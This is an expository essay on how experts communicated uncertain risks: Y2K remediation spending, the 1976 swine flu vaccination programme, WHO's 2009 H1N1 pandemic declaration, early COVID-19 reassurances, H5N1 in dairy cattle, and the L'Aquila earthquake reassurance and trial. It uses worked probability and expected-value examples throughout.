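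Quiggin's explanation for the overspending is persuasive. Managers had little to gain from arguing for waiting, even if they were right, and might be sued if anything broke. If they paid for every repair, they could credit the repairs with the quiet New Year. Fear of another false alarm made NASA more cautious after its Arctic ozone warning, but in 1999 very few people in large organizations had a reason to say that the warnings were exaggerated.

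### The replies

One reply is that those who did little benefited from other people's work. Software makers corrected their products for every customer, and multinational companies repaired their branches and pressed local suppliers to do the same. Those who started late also paid much less, because better tools cut the cost of repairs from $1–2 per line of code in 1996 to a few cents later. The bill for a 500,000-line program fell from at least $500,000 to perhaps $15,000. They also knew which kinds of equipment others had already found to be safe.

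Quiggin answers that this does not fit the official story, in which engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia did not wait and copy others, as Italy did. Waiting might have been sensible for Australia alone, but if every country had waited, nobody would have developed the cheap tools. The countries that depended most on computers also had the most to lose by waiting.

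Defenders of the spending also say that other countries depended less on computers. This is reasonable for very poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. Thomas quotes figures showing that Italy spent $97 per telephone line on precautions in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States. IDC's estimate of American spending over all years was about $780 per line. Even if Italy spent nothing in other years, it still spent about an eighth as much per line as the United States, so it is a better example of a country with cheap precautions than of one with none.

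Some countries also had more failures than they officially reported. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. But a government could hardly have hidden a long national power cut, so underreporting could have concealed only small failures.

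Thomas's strongest evidence is the list of faults that engineers found and removed. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. When operators at a Swedish nuclear plant moved its computers' clocks forward, the computers shut down the reactor. BP found an error on its oil platforms that, in the company's view, justified its whole programme. These cases show that some repairs to critical systems were worthwhile, which Quiggin does not deny. But people remember and repeat the dramatic finds, so the list does not show that the average repair was worthwhile.

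### The preparedness paradox

Rankin (2000) reports in *Y2K* that within a week of the New Year some people were saying the bug had never existed. People would have reacted this way even if the repairs had prevented a disaster, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts' warnings about climate change. Quiggin (2009), himself a critic of the spending, notes in *An echo of Y2K* that climate sceptics took up the example only after the date had passed quietly, and that almost none of them had supported him beforehand.

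A quiet outcome neither refutes nor vindicates a warning, because it can follow either precautions that worked or precautions that were never needed. Suppose someone in 1999 thought the danger was equally likely to be serious or trivial, and that a country that had repaired its computers had a 90% chance of a quiet New Year if the danger was serious and a 99% chance if it was trivial. By Bayes' rule, a quiet New Year there would lower the probability that the danger had been serious only from 50% to about 48%.

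A quiet New Year in a country that had made no repairs would be far more informative. If the chance of one was 10% under serious danger and 99% under trivial danger, it would lower the probability that the danger was serious from 50% to about 9%. This is why Quiggin's examples matter more than the calm in the United States. But if free corrections from software makers had raised that 10% to 50% without anyone noticing, the probability would fall only to about 34%. Much of the dispute between Quiggin and Thomas is about how unprotected places like Italy were. The American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 were easier to judge, because the feared epidemic did not appear in unvaccinated countries either.

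### A disaster prevented or imagined

Researchers could have learned a good deal about the Year 2000 threat, although the International Y2K Cooperation Center wrote that its full extent "will never be known". They could have compared similar firms that did and did not repair the same program, after checking that the second group had not received an automatic correction. They could also have run unrepaired copies of a system with the clock set forward and recorded what each fault did. The Center complained that people too often failed to ask "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready. A "failure" in an embedded processor often meant that a report showed the wrong date while the machine kept working.

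Shops that ignored a free update to their card-payment software charged customers more than once, so that fault was real, but the harm was small and reversible. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those (4%) had a problem. Kraft would have had to stop any affected production line because it could not be sure that the food was properly cooked. Analysts had expected 2–3% of embedded chips in general to fail, but after tests in the last quarter of 1999 the forecast fell to 0.001%, or 10 in a million.

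So the danger to financial and office records seems to have been real, though most faults would have been a nuisance. The danger from embedded chips, on which predictions of social collapse depended, was largely imagined. Engineers could not have known this in 1993, and most of the money had been spent by the time tests showed it. By the C/L threshold, an expensive repair is justified at a much lower chance of failure for a missile or a reactor than for a payroll program that staff can correct in a day.

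Quiggin's policy of repairing critical systems thoroughly and waiting for the rest to fail therefore looks about right for 1999, provided somebody watched for silent errors like the one in Sheffield. His stronger claim, that most of the money was wasted, remains unproven. Australia's only official account of its programme was 17 pages long and did not weigh costs against benefits. When Quiggin looked back after 25 years in *Y2K*, he found almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question and hardly anyone who had changed their mind.

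## Pandemic warnings in 1976, 2009 and 2020

Experts who warn of a pandemic usually do not know whether one is coming, whereas the engineers who warned about the Year 2000 problem knew when it would occur. In 1976, American officials prepared for a pandemic that never came. In 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared one that killed far fewer people than many had feared. Early in 2020, when a much deadlier virus was spreading, many experts told the public that ordinary influenza was the greater danger.

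### Thirteen sick soldiers

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, came down with fevers and coughs. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the sick men had ordinary seasonal flu, but on 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta found that four, including the dead man, had swine flu. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans.

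The men had apparently infected one another, and hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to the virus. The last two large changes in the influenza virus, in 1957 and 1968, had each led to a pandemic. That same week Edwin Kilbourne, a leading virologist, wrote in The New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years, a cycle he based on three dates, and that another was imminent.

Investigators eventually identified 13 men who had been hospitalized with swine flu or had died of it. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) estimates that the virus infected about 230 recruits, and reports that nobody isolated it outside the base. It seems to have died out there in February. The one death works out to a fatality rate of 8% among the 13 patients, or 0.4% among the estimated 230 infections, but a single death is too little evidence for either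 figure.

### How 2% became "will"

On 10 March, CDC's outside advisers on vaccination met. Two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, later interviewed them for an inquiry requested by the government. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reports that Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely, while most of the others privately put the chance between 2% and 20%. The advisers did not discuss these numbers at the meeting. They agreed only that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should start making a vaccine.

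One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead officials to store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered. CDC's director, David Sencer, and his staff feared that once a second outbreak began, air travel would spread the virus faster than doctors could vaccinate people. Manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in eggs, also had to order the eggs within two weeks. Sencer therefore put production and vaccination in a single proposal with a single deadline.

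Officials described the danger differently as the proposal moved up through the government:

| March 1976 | Who | How they described the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most of the advisers, privately | A 2–20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13 | Sencer, in a memo | "A strong possibility" |
| 15 | A health official, asked for the probability | "Unknown" |
| 15 | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans" |
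| 24 | President Ford, in public | "A very real possibility" of an epidemic |

Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that no politician could face voters after a disaster and explain that the chance had been "just two or five percent". But his note exaggerated the chance of a million deaths as well as the chance of a pandemic. For that many people to die, the virus would have to spread and also be about as deadly as in 1918, so the chance is the product of two probabilities. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some advisers may have had the same figure in mind for each. If so, the chance of a disaster on the scale of 1918 was between 1 in 2,500 (0.02 × 0.02) and 1 in 25 (0.2 × 0.2). None of the advisers expected a literal repeat of 1918, because doctors now had antibiotics.

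On 24 March Ford consulted a group of scientists, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. When he asked for objections, nobody spoke. Many of the scientists assumed that he had already decided, and one later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was certain. Alexander had not been invited. Ford then announced that the government would buy enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

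The show of hands recorded the advisers' agreement on what to do, but not their estimates of the danger. An adviser who put the chance of a pandemic at 2% and one who put it at 20% could both vote for the programme, just as people with very different estimates of the risk could sign the 2023 statement on extinction from AI.

In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg explain that many doctors thought it unprofessional to express a personal judgment as a number, especially to laypeople who might misunderstand it. Sencer and the assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, were proud of having refused to do so. Their restraint made the danger sound larger, although scientific restraint usually makes a danger sound smaller. Without a number, officials thought of the 1918 flu pandemic, about which Cooper had heard ghastly stories from his father, a physician.

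Who first brought up 1918 is still in dispute. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, blame a member of Mathews's staff and say that CDC had deliberately played the comparison down. Walter Dowdle, who ran CDC's laboratory work on the virus, recalls in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that no one at the advisers' meeting equated the two viruses. That may be true, but Sencer's memo linked the new virus to the one of 1918 and gave that pandemic's death toll near the top of its list of facts, where busy officials could hardly have ignored it.

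### Forty million injections

Vaccinations began on 1 October. The manufacturers had refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them from lawsuits, and Sencer and Millar think this convinced people that something was wrong with it. Three elderly people in Pittsburgh died after being vaccinated at the same clinic. Investigators found no connection, but the news frightened people across the country. Even so, more than 40 million people were vaccinated in under three months, twice as many as in any earlier flu season.

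In late November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Doctors elsewhere soon reported more cases. Early data suggested that vaccinated people were eleven times as likely as others to develop it, although their risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and their risk of dying from it 1 in 2 million. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives a similar estimate of one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 among 40 million. Swine flu had not spread anywhere in the world, so even a rare side effect outweighed the vaccine's benefit. The government suspended the programme on 16 December.

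Newspapers called the 1976 swine flu vaccination program a fiasco, and Sencer lost his job in February 1977. He and Millar later maintained that when officials have to choose between doing too much and too little to save lives, they should do too much. Kilbourne also defended his call for immediate vaccination, writing in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that he had used what science there was in an unprecedented situation.

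The advisers' private estimates support part of this defence. A 1 in 2,500 chance of a million deaths means 400 expected deaths, and a 1 in 25 chance means 40,000. If the vaccine had reached everyone and worked perfectly, the $135 million program would have cost about $340,000 per expected life saved at the low estimate and $3,400 at the high one. Even the low estimate could therefore have justified making the vaccine, and Sencer did not need to call a pandemic a "strong possibility".

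The case for injecting people before a second outbreak was weaker. Some skeptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated their populations within two months if swine flu had reappeared. That might have been too slow, as Sencer feared, but waiting would have spared people the side effects if the virus never returned. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have prepared for mass vaccination and announced a trigger for starting it, such as a second outbreak of a certain size, which would have answered Alexander's question.

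### WHO declares a pandemic

In April 2009 another new swine flu virus appeared in Mexico and the United States, and health agencies applied some of the lessons of 1976. CDC, which had seldom held press conferences in 1976, held 21 open briefings within about a month of the new outbreak. The American government paid for a vaccine before deciding whether to use it. European researchers watched closely for Guillain-Barré syndrome because of what had happened in 1976, as *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines* explains.

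WHO had a trigger of the kind that Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended, a scale of six phases. On 11 June, when 74 countries had confirmed cases, WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared phase 6, a pandemic. But the phases measured how widely a virus had spread, not how many people it killed. Chan said the same day that she expected the pandemic to be of moderate severity, at least in its early days. Several European governments had confused spread with severity, as Mathews had in 1976, and had signed "sleeping contracts" to buy vaccine as soon as WHO declared a pandemic, however mild.

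WHO's wording added to the confusion. It had long described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", but removed that phrase in early May, weeks before the declaration. Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee examines undue influence coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010) reports that WHO denied having changed its definition. It said the phrase was only a description on its website and had never been part of the formal criteria. Even if that was true, the public could not have known it and had good reason to think "pandemic" meant mass death.

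### "Faked pandemics"

In December 2009 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, submitted a motion to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose members came from the parliaments of 47 countries. The motion, *Faked Pandemics* (Wodarg, 2009), claimed that drug companies had influenced scientists and health agencies "to alarm governments worldwide" in order to sell drugs and vaccines.

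The best evidence for the suspicion came in June 2010 from a joint investigation by the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010) found that Fred Hayden was being paid by Roche, which made the antiviral Tamiflu, when he wrote WHO's 2004 guidance on using antiviral drugs in a pandemic. Two experts who wrote other parts of the guidance had also received money from drug companies. All three told the *BMJ* that WHO required experts at its meetings to declare their interests, and two had declared their ties in medical journals. But WHO did not publish the declarations with its guidance. It also kept secret the names of nearly all 16 members of the committee that advised Chan on declaring a pandemic, saying that this protected them from outside influence.

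Cohen and Carter showed that readers of WHO's advice lacked information they needed to judge it, but not that anyone had changed the advice for money. Michael Osterholm, an infectious-disease expert at the University of Minnesota, made the second point in CIDRAP News' *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* (2010). He added that few researchers knew much about influenza antivirals, and that excluding everyone who had worked with industry would exclude "the universe of expertise". Mara (2010) reports in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic* that Chan insisted commercial interests had never entered her decision, "not for one second". Her denial would have been easier to believe if WHO had published the names.

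The British politician Paul Flynn investigated Wodarg's complaint for the Assembly. He concluded in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010) that WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger, wasted public money and frightened people unnecessarily. On 24 June the Assembly adopted a critical resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (PACE, 2010). In August WHO finally published its advisers' names and declarations of interest. Flynn welcomed this but, according to PACE, said that the experts "got it wrong".

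WHO had meanwhile asked a committee to review its conduct, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had helped write the report on 1976. Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response* quotes the committee's draft findings that WHO had performed well in many ways, with some shortcomings but no malfeasance, and that the world was "ill-prepared" for a severe pandemic. People's Health Movement's *13.02 Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* adds that the committee found no improper influence by vaccine makers but made several serious criticisms. In its final report, in 2011, the committee faulted WHO for having no consistent way to describe severity. The committee was not entirely independent. Cohen and Carter point out that 13 of its 29 members were on WHO's own list of experts for such emergencies, and one had chaired the secret committee.

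### How many people died in 2009

When Flynn wrote, laboratories had confirmed 17,919 deaths worldwide. Most people who die of influenza are never tested, so researchers later estimated the total from death records. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013) estimated 123,000 to 203,000 deaths in the last nine months of 2009, seven to eleven times the confirmed number. *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* gives the same range. But seasonal influenza kills an estimated 290,000 to 650,000 people a year (Paget, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2019, *Global mortality associated with seasonal influenza epidemics*). The pandemic may therefore have killed fewer people than an ordinary year of flu, although its victims were much younger.

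So the pandemic was real, and Wodarg was wrong to call it "faked". Flynn's complaint that WHO had overrated it is harder to assess. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer told the *BMJ* that WHO had no scientific basis for estimating two billion cases. He said it had kept to that estimate even after a winter in which only one or two people in a thousand caught the virus in Australia and New Zealand. That rate seems to count only confirmed cases. Later antibody surveys suggested the virus had infected about a quarter of the world's population, or 1.6 billion people, so WHO's estimate was fairly close.

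In July 2009 Britain's chief medical officer told hospitals to plan for as many as 65,000 deaths from swine flu. He meant this as a worst case, but newspapers put it in headlines. Fewer than 500 people in Britain died. To plan, hospitals need to know the worst plausible number, but when that number reaches the public, people also need to know how unlikely it is.

The dispute made it harder to prepare for the next pandemic. The French health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, but fewer than one in ten French people took it. In 2010 she warned that the effects of the campaign against the vaccine were "potentially devastating". Over the next decade France let its emergency reserve of face masks shrink from more than a billion to just over 100 million. Few politicians would have wanted to be criticised as Bachelot had been, though cost and a change in who was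 responsible for storing masks also played a part.

### "Risk is low" in early 2020

In January 2020 a new coronavirus was spreading in Wuhan, China. American experts and journalists often compared the disease, later named COVID-19, with influenza. *The Washington Post* told readers on 1 February to "get a grippe", because flu was a much bigger threat "for now". The official statements included these:

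| Date | Statement | Was it true that day? | What many people took it to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | WHO: Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of spread between people | As a report of what they had announced, yes | The virus does not spread between people |
| 21 January | Anthony Fauci, the leading US government expert on infectious disease: not a major threat to Americans | Perhaps, as the country had one confirmed case | It will not become one |
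| 1 February | Jerome Adams, the US surgeon general: risk is low for coronavirus but high for flu | Yes, judging by known cases | Flu will kill more Americans this year |
| 17 February | Fauci: the danger in the United States is "just minuscule" | Probably, for the average person | People need not prepare |

Adams's comparison reasonably described that week. The CDC estimated that flu had already killed 10,000 Americans that season, and fewer than ten people in the country had tested positive for the coronavirus. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed about 350,000 Americans.

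Current case counts are a poor way to forecast an epidemic, because infections multiply. Suppose ten people had the virus on 1 February and infections doubled every four days. By 1 April, 60 days later, they would have doubled 15 times, to about 328,000. An official could truthfully have said on 1 February that almost nobody was at risk, but people could not have judged their risk in April from that. The counts in February 2020 were also unreliable, because the CDC's first test kits were faulty and American laboratories tested very few people.

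The comparison with flu would have been misleading even if it correctly predicted the most likely outcome, because a small chance of a very high death toll can make the average outcome much worse than the most likely one. Suppose that flu was certain to kill 35,000 people that year, and that the new virus had a 90% chance of killing 100 people and a 10% chance of killing 500,000. Flu would probably have killed more people, but the expected death toll from the new virus would have been higher, at about 50,000.

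In 2020, some officials distinguished the current risk from what might happen later. On 30 January, Britain's chief medical officers raised the country's risk level from low to moderate. They explained that the risk to individuals had not changed but that the government should plan for all eventualities. On 24 February, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the virus "absolutely" had pandemic potential but the world was not yet in a pandemic.

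The next day Nancy Messonnier of CDC told reporters the virus would almost certainly spread in the United States and that the disruption to everyday life might be severe. In January she had repeatedly called the immediate risk low. Stock prices fell, and a White House economic adviser said the government had contained the virus. On 29 February Fauci told television viewers that they did not need to change their habits yet because the risk was still low, but that this could change. He was right to add that caveat, but his reassurance was already doubtful because the virus was spreading unnoticed in Washington State, where officials announced a death that day.

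### Officials' fear of panic

Officials often hold back a warning because they think the public will panic. In February 1976, the American officials who first discussed the Fort Dix cases agreed to avoid publicity until they knew more, although CDC abandoned this within days. In 2020 Tedros said he was not yet using the word "pandemic" because it did not fit the facts and might cause fear. President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward on 19 March that he had wanted to play the virus down "because I don't want to create a panic". Six weeks earlier he had told Woodward privately that it was deadlier than even a severe flu.

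Sociologists who study disasters have found that panic, by which they usually mean frantic flight without concern for others, is much rarer than officials expect. Enrico Quarantelli, who began collecting accounts of disasters in the 1950s, found few cases, mostly among people who thought their last way out was closing. Newspapers reported a stampede when a crush killed eleven people at a rock concert in Cincinnati in 1979, but Norris Johnson studied witness statements and found that many people in the crowd had tried to help one another. John Drury and colleagues found the same pattern among survivors of the 2005 London bombings, who described far more help than selfishness. In fires, people die more often because they leave too late than because they run.

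Lee Clarke and Caron Chess of Rutgers University concluded in 2008 that the people most likely to panic may be those in charge, who withhold information or overreact because they expect the public to lose control. They called this "elite panic".

These findings apply less well to epidemics, because an infection is invisible and may threaten a city for months, whereas a fire is visible and lasts for minutes. In 1994 several hundred thousand people fled the Indian city of Surat after reports of plague, and they could have spread the disease. In March 2020 shoppers in many countries emptied shelves of toilet paper despite weeks of reassurance, though buying extra supplies before a lockdown is not irrational. The research puts the burden of proof on an official who wants to withhold a warning, although it does not show that warnings are harmless.

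### Sandman's case against over-reassurance

Peter Sandman, an American who advises governments and companies on how to talk about risk, had been criticizing this habit for years. He and his wife, the physician Jody Lanard, called officials' fear of public fear "panic panic". They argue that people who hear about a new danger often overreact briefly, which helps them get used to it before it arrives. An official who tells them not to worry takes away that chance to adjust, and loses their trust if the danger then grows.

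Sandman advises officials to put the alarming possibility in the main clause of a sentence and the comforting fact in a subordinate one. "Although we have seen few cases so far, this could become a severe pandemic" contains the same facts as "Although this could become a severe pandemic, we have seen few cases so far", but listeners will probably remember the first as a warning and the second as reassurance. He also advises them to admit what they do not know, say what might happen next, and give people something to do. On 23 February 2020, Sandman and Lanard urged officials to tell the public that the virus would probably cause a pandemic and that everyone should prepare. Messonnier gave the public much the same message two days later.

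Sandman drew this advice mostly from his experience as a consultant. The disasters that experts warn of do not always happen. Sandman recalls in his *Pandemic Flu and Other Infectious Diseases Index* that when he and Lanard wrote their first column on pandemic flu in December 2004, many experts thought a catastrophic pandemic of H5N1 bird flu might be close. None had come by October 2014, though he wrote then that it "still could."

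That record helps explain why experts in 2020 were reluctant to sound an alarm. SARS, a related coronavirus, had killed fewer than 800 people in 2003 before health workers stopped it. Bird flu had not spread between people, the 2009 pandemic had been mild, and in 2014 many Americans had feared an Ebola epidemic that never reached them. An expert who had reassured Americans each time would have been right. In early 2020, flu was also killing people, and a flu vaccine was available. Experts had little reliable information from China, and some worried that alarm would lead to attacks on people of Chinese descent. Many also qualified their reassurances with words such as "currently" or "for now", which headline writers and readers tended to drop.

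This is a good defence of what experts said in mid-January, but a weaker one of what they said in mid-February, when China had locked down cities of millions and the virus had spread between people in several countries. SARS was also an imperfect guide, because people with SARS were most infectious after they became clearly ill, which made them easier to isolate. In mid-February an expert could still have called the current risk low, but had no good reason to omit that it might soon be high.

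### H5N1 after COVID-19

Agencies again had to decide how to describe a possible pandemic when H5N1 began spreading among American dairy cattle in 2024. By early 2025 the United States had recorded 70 human cases, mostly mild ones among farm workers, and one death, in Louisiana. Worldwide, by contrast, nearly half of the about 990 cases WHO had counted since 2003 were fatal, although doctors had probably missed many mild infections.

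In 2025 CDC described the current risk to the general public from bird flu as low. WHO and two international agencies for agriculture and animal health reached the same conclusion in July, and rated the risk to people who work with infected animals as low to moderate. These ratings did not mean that a pandemic was unlikely. CDC assesses pandemic risk separately, by having experts score a virus from 1 to 10 on how likely it is to start spreading easily between people and on how much harm it would do if it did. CDC rated several H5N1 viruses from American patients as "moderate" on both scales.

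CDC therefore stated current risk and pandemic potential separately. It also distinguished spread from severity, which Mathews had confused in 1976, and told the public what would change its assessment, such as evidence that H5N1 was spreading easily between people. But its main public message was that the current risk was low, and the scores for pandemic potential appeared in technical documents that few people read. In July 2025 CDC ended its emergency response and moved its H5N1 updates into its routine influenza reports.

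The scores are also not probabilities. A reader who sees "moderate" might think of a 1% or a 20% chance of a pandemic each year. Sencer's advisers had about as wide a range in mind when they raised no objection to "a strong possibility".

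## The L'Aquila earthquake: reassurance before a disaster

On 31 March 2009 an Italian official told anxious residents of L'Aquila, a city in the Apennine mountains, that they were in no danger. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people in the city and nearby towns. A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter. Experts who wrongly play down a danger usually risk only embarrassment, as with early reassurance about COVID-19.

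### A winter of tremors

Earthquakes had largely destroyed L'Aquila in 1461 and 1703. In October 2008 small tremors began again, and they became more frequent through the winter. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) gives the prosecutor's count as 69 in January, 78 in February and 100 in March. Seismologists use the term *swarm* for a cluster of earthquakes in which no single large one stands out, and most swarms end without a disaster. Even so, local families had an old custom of leaving their houses after a tremor. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, remembered that whenever the ground shook at night, his father took everyone to a small square, where the children slept in the car.

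Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a physics laboratory under a nearby mountain, thought he could predict earthquakes by measuring radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock. Rock under strain develops tiny cracks, which can release more gas, and Giuliani believed that radon levels changed in the 24 hours before an earthquake. He had built four radon detectors, and his predictions spread through the media and by mobile phone. At least two, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms. According to *Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014), Giuliani warned the authorities at the end of March that a strong earthquake was possible within a week, probably at Sulmona, a town well to the south-east. He says that officials then accused him of causing public alarm and forbade him to make further announcements.

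On 30 March a tremor of magnitude 4.1, the strongest so far, shook the city. Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Civil Protection Department, called a meeting in L'Aquila of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the government on natural hazards. A wiretap recorded him telling a local official that "we want to reassure the public" and that the meeting would be "more of a media operation". *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) reports that Bertolaso also described what the experts would say, which was that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence because they would release energy and the damaging one would never come.

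### The meeting and the interview

The experts met for about an hour on 31 March, with nearly a dozen local officials and other non-scientists in the room. Someone asked whether the swarm might lead to an earthquake like that of 1703. Enzo Boschi, who headed the national geophysics institute, replied that this was unlikely in the short term, "but the possibility cannot be totally excluded". In the English version in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the commission concluded that there was no reason to consider a series of small tremors "a sure precursor of a strong event". The Italian sentence that Alexander quotes from the minutes has no word for "sure". The word matters because small tremors make a large earthquake more likely, though they are never a sure sign of one.

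The experts hardly discussed what residents should do. Boschi himself complained about this later in a letter to the department.

Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, had spoken to television reporters before the meeting. He said the swarm posed "no danger" and that scientists had assured him it was "a favourable situation because of the continuous discharge of energy". When a journalist suggested that everyone have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local red. Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* adds that local media welcomed the news, and that at a press conference after the meeting he and the mayor urged people to stay calm.

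The claim about energy was wrong. Energy increases about 32 times with each whole step in magnitude, so a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases as much as roughly 2,800 magnitude 4 tremors. Bertolaso's hundred tremors would have released less than 4% of that. An earthquake also shifts stress onto neighbouring rock, which can set off more earthquakes. Two of the scientists at the meeting told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the claim. De Bernardinis, a hydraulic engineer, said through his lawyer that he had only repeated what scientists told him.

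Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April a tremor of magnitude 3.9 shook the city. Vittorini's wife and nine-year-old daughter were frightened, and the family debated whether to spend the night outside. He remembered hearing that each tremor made a large earthquake less likely, and persuaded them to stay. At 3:32 a.m. an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 brought down their apartment building. Vittorini survived the collapse, which killed his wife and daughter.

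### Three separate claims

Officials had good evidence that Giuliani's method was unsound and that nobody can predict earthquakes. Neither point implied that residents were safe, and officials had no good evidence that they were.

After the disaster, the Italian government appointed Jordan and colleagues as an international commission. They interviewed Giuliani and reviewed the research on radon. Scientists have reported changes in radon before dozens of earthquakes, but only about 10% of all unusual readings precede an earthquake, and those seldom appear on more than one or two instruments. The commission found no convincing link between Giuliani's measurements and the tremors. His warning also named the wrong town, Sulmona, and evacuating it would not have protected L'Aquila.

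Discrediting Giuliani's method did not change the danger of an earthquake. Similarly, discounting a warning because it comes from people with shares to sell is not evidence of safety.

Jordan and colleagues define a *prediction* as a definite statement that an earthquake of a certain size will or will not happen in a given place and period, while a *forecast* gives only a probability. Telling people that no large earthquake is coming is therefore also a prediction, which the commission calls an "anti-alarm". An official who says that nobody can predict earthquakes, and then that there is no danger, contradicts himself. According to Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, the judge at the first trial reasoned the same way.

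The judge's argument needs qualifying, because the experts could honestly have said that a disaster was very unlikely that week, as Boschi did in the meeting. A daily forecast that no large earthquake would strike L'Aquila would probably be right every day for centuries, but nobody could honestly say that there was no danger.

Jordan thinks Giuliani's predictions distracted the authorities, who let themselves be "snookered" into giving a yes-or-no answer about whether a larger earthquake was coming. Many people took their correction of Giuliani as a promise of safety, which is a familiar risk when scientists are expected to debunk false claims.

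### A hundredfold increase to less than 1%

After the earthquake, scientists calculated how much the swarm had raised the chance of an earthquake that size. They used a model in which every earthquake can trigger others, with larger ones triggering more and the effect fading over time. For the day of the disaster, the estimated chance was 5 to 25 times the long-term average across an area of about 3,600 square kilometres, and about 100 times the average in the smaller area where the tremors had been concentrated. Even there, Jordan and colleagues report, the probability for that day was far below 1%.

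A very small probability can still be small after it is multiplied by 100. Suppose a destructive earthquake strikes near the city once every 1,000 years on average. The chance on an ordinary day is then about 1 in 365,000, and a hundredfold increase raises it to about 1 in 3,650, or 0.03%.

Other methods gave higher figures. One, based on how often tremors had preceded large earthquakes, gave a chance of about 0.8% over three days. In 1988 the engineer Giuseppe Grandori and colleagues had studied swarms in three other parts of Italy and found that a major earthquake followed a medium-sized shock within several days about 2% of the time. These estimates are uncertain and cover different periods and areas. But even at Grandori's rate, an official who raised the alarm after every such shock would have been wrong about 98% of the time.

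People can easily confuse how often large earthquakes follow smaller ones with how often smaller ones lead to large ones. Of 26 large Italian earthquakes over about 60 years, six (23%) struck within three days after a moderate tremor nearby, so this pattern is fairly common. But smaller shocks rarely lead to a disaster, because there are so many more of them. In a typical active region, earthquakes become ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. Accurate information could therefore have alarmed or reassured a resident, depending on whether they asked how past disasters had started or how swarms usually end.

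Whether a 0.8% chance justifies a precaution depends on how burdensome the precaution is. If the earthquake would kill 309 people, the expected number of deaths over the three days is about 2.5. Moving all of L'Aquila's roughly 73,000 residents out for those days would displace nearly 30,000 people for each life saved on average, and the authorities would have to do the same for many other swarms. Reminding people to leave weak buildings after a strong tremor takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing at a much lower probability.

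Many families in L'Aquila already took this simple precaution, and the official reassurance encouraged them to give it up. Even a perfectly accurate estimate would have shown that a disaster was unlikely, so the reassurance did the most harm by changing what people did. John Mutter, a seismologist at Columbia University, told Hall that people know earthquakes are unpredictable and "just want clear advice on what they should do".

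### Forecasts in quiet times

Jordan and colleagues recommended that Italy publish earthquake probabilities continuously, even when nothing unusual is happening, which they call *operational earthquake forecasting*. Seismologists regularly update a statistical model with data on new tremors, test it against later earthquakes and publish the results. The US Geological Survey had published similar forecasts for California since 2005, as hourly maps of the chance of strong shaking. Astronomers also routinely publish small probabilities of asteroid impacts.

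A figure such as 0.03% means little to someone who first sees it during a crisis. It sounds negligible, while "a hundred times the usual risk" sounds terrifying, but both may describe the same situation. People who had followed the figure for years would know what was normal and could see how far it had risen. Jordan therefore advises agencies not to introduce new kinds of information in an emergency. Regular forecasts would also reduce the influence of amateurs like Giuliani, whose predictions people took seriously partly because officials offered no figures of their own.

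The commission also wanted governments to weigh costs and benefits and decide in advance how to respond when the probability of an earthquake passed set thresholds. Scientists would estimate the hazard, and officials would decide whether it justified measures such as closing schools. This division of roles would have helped in L'Aquila, where Bertolaso had decided what to tell the public before he had the experts' assessment.

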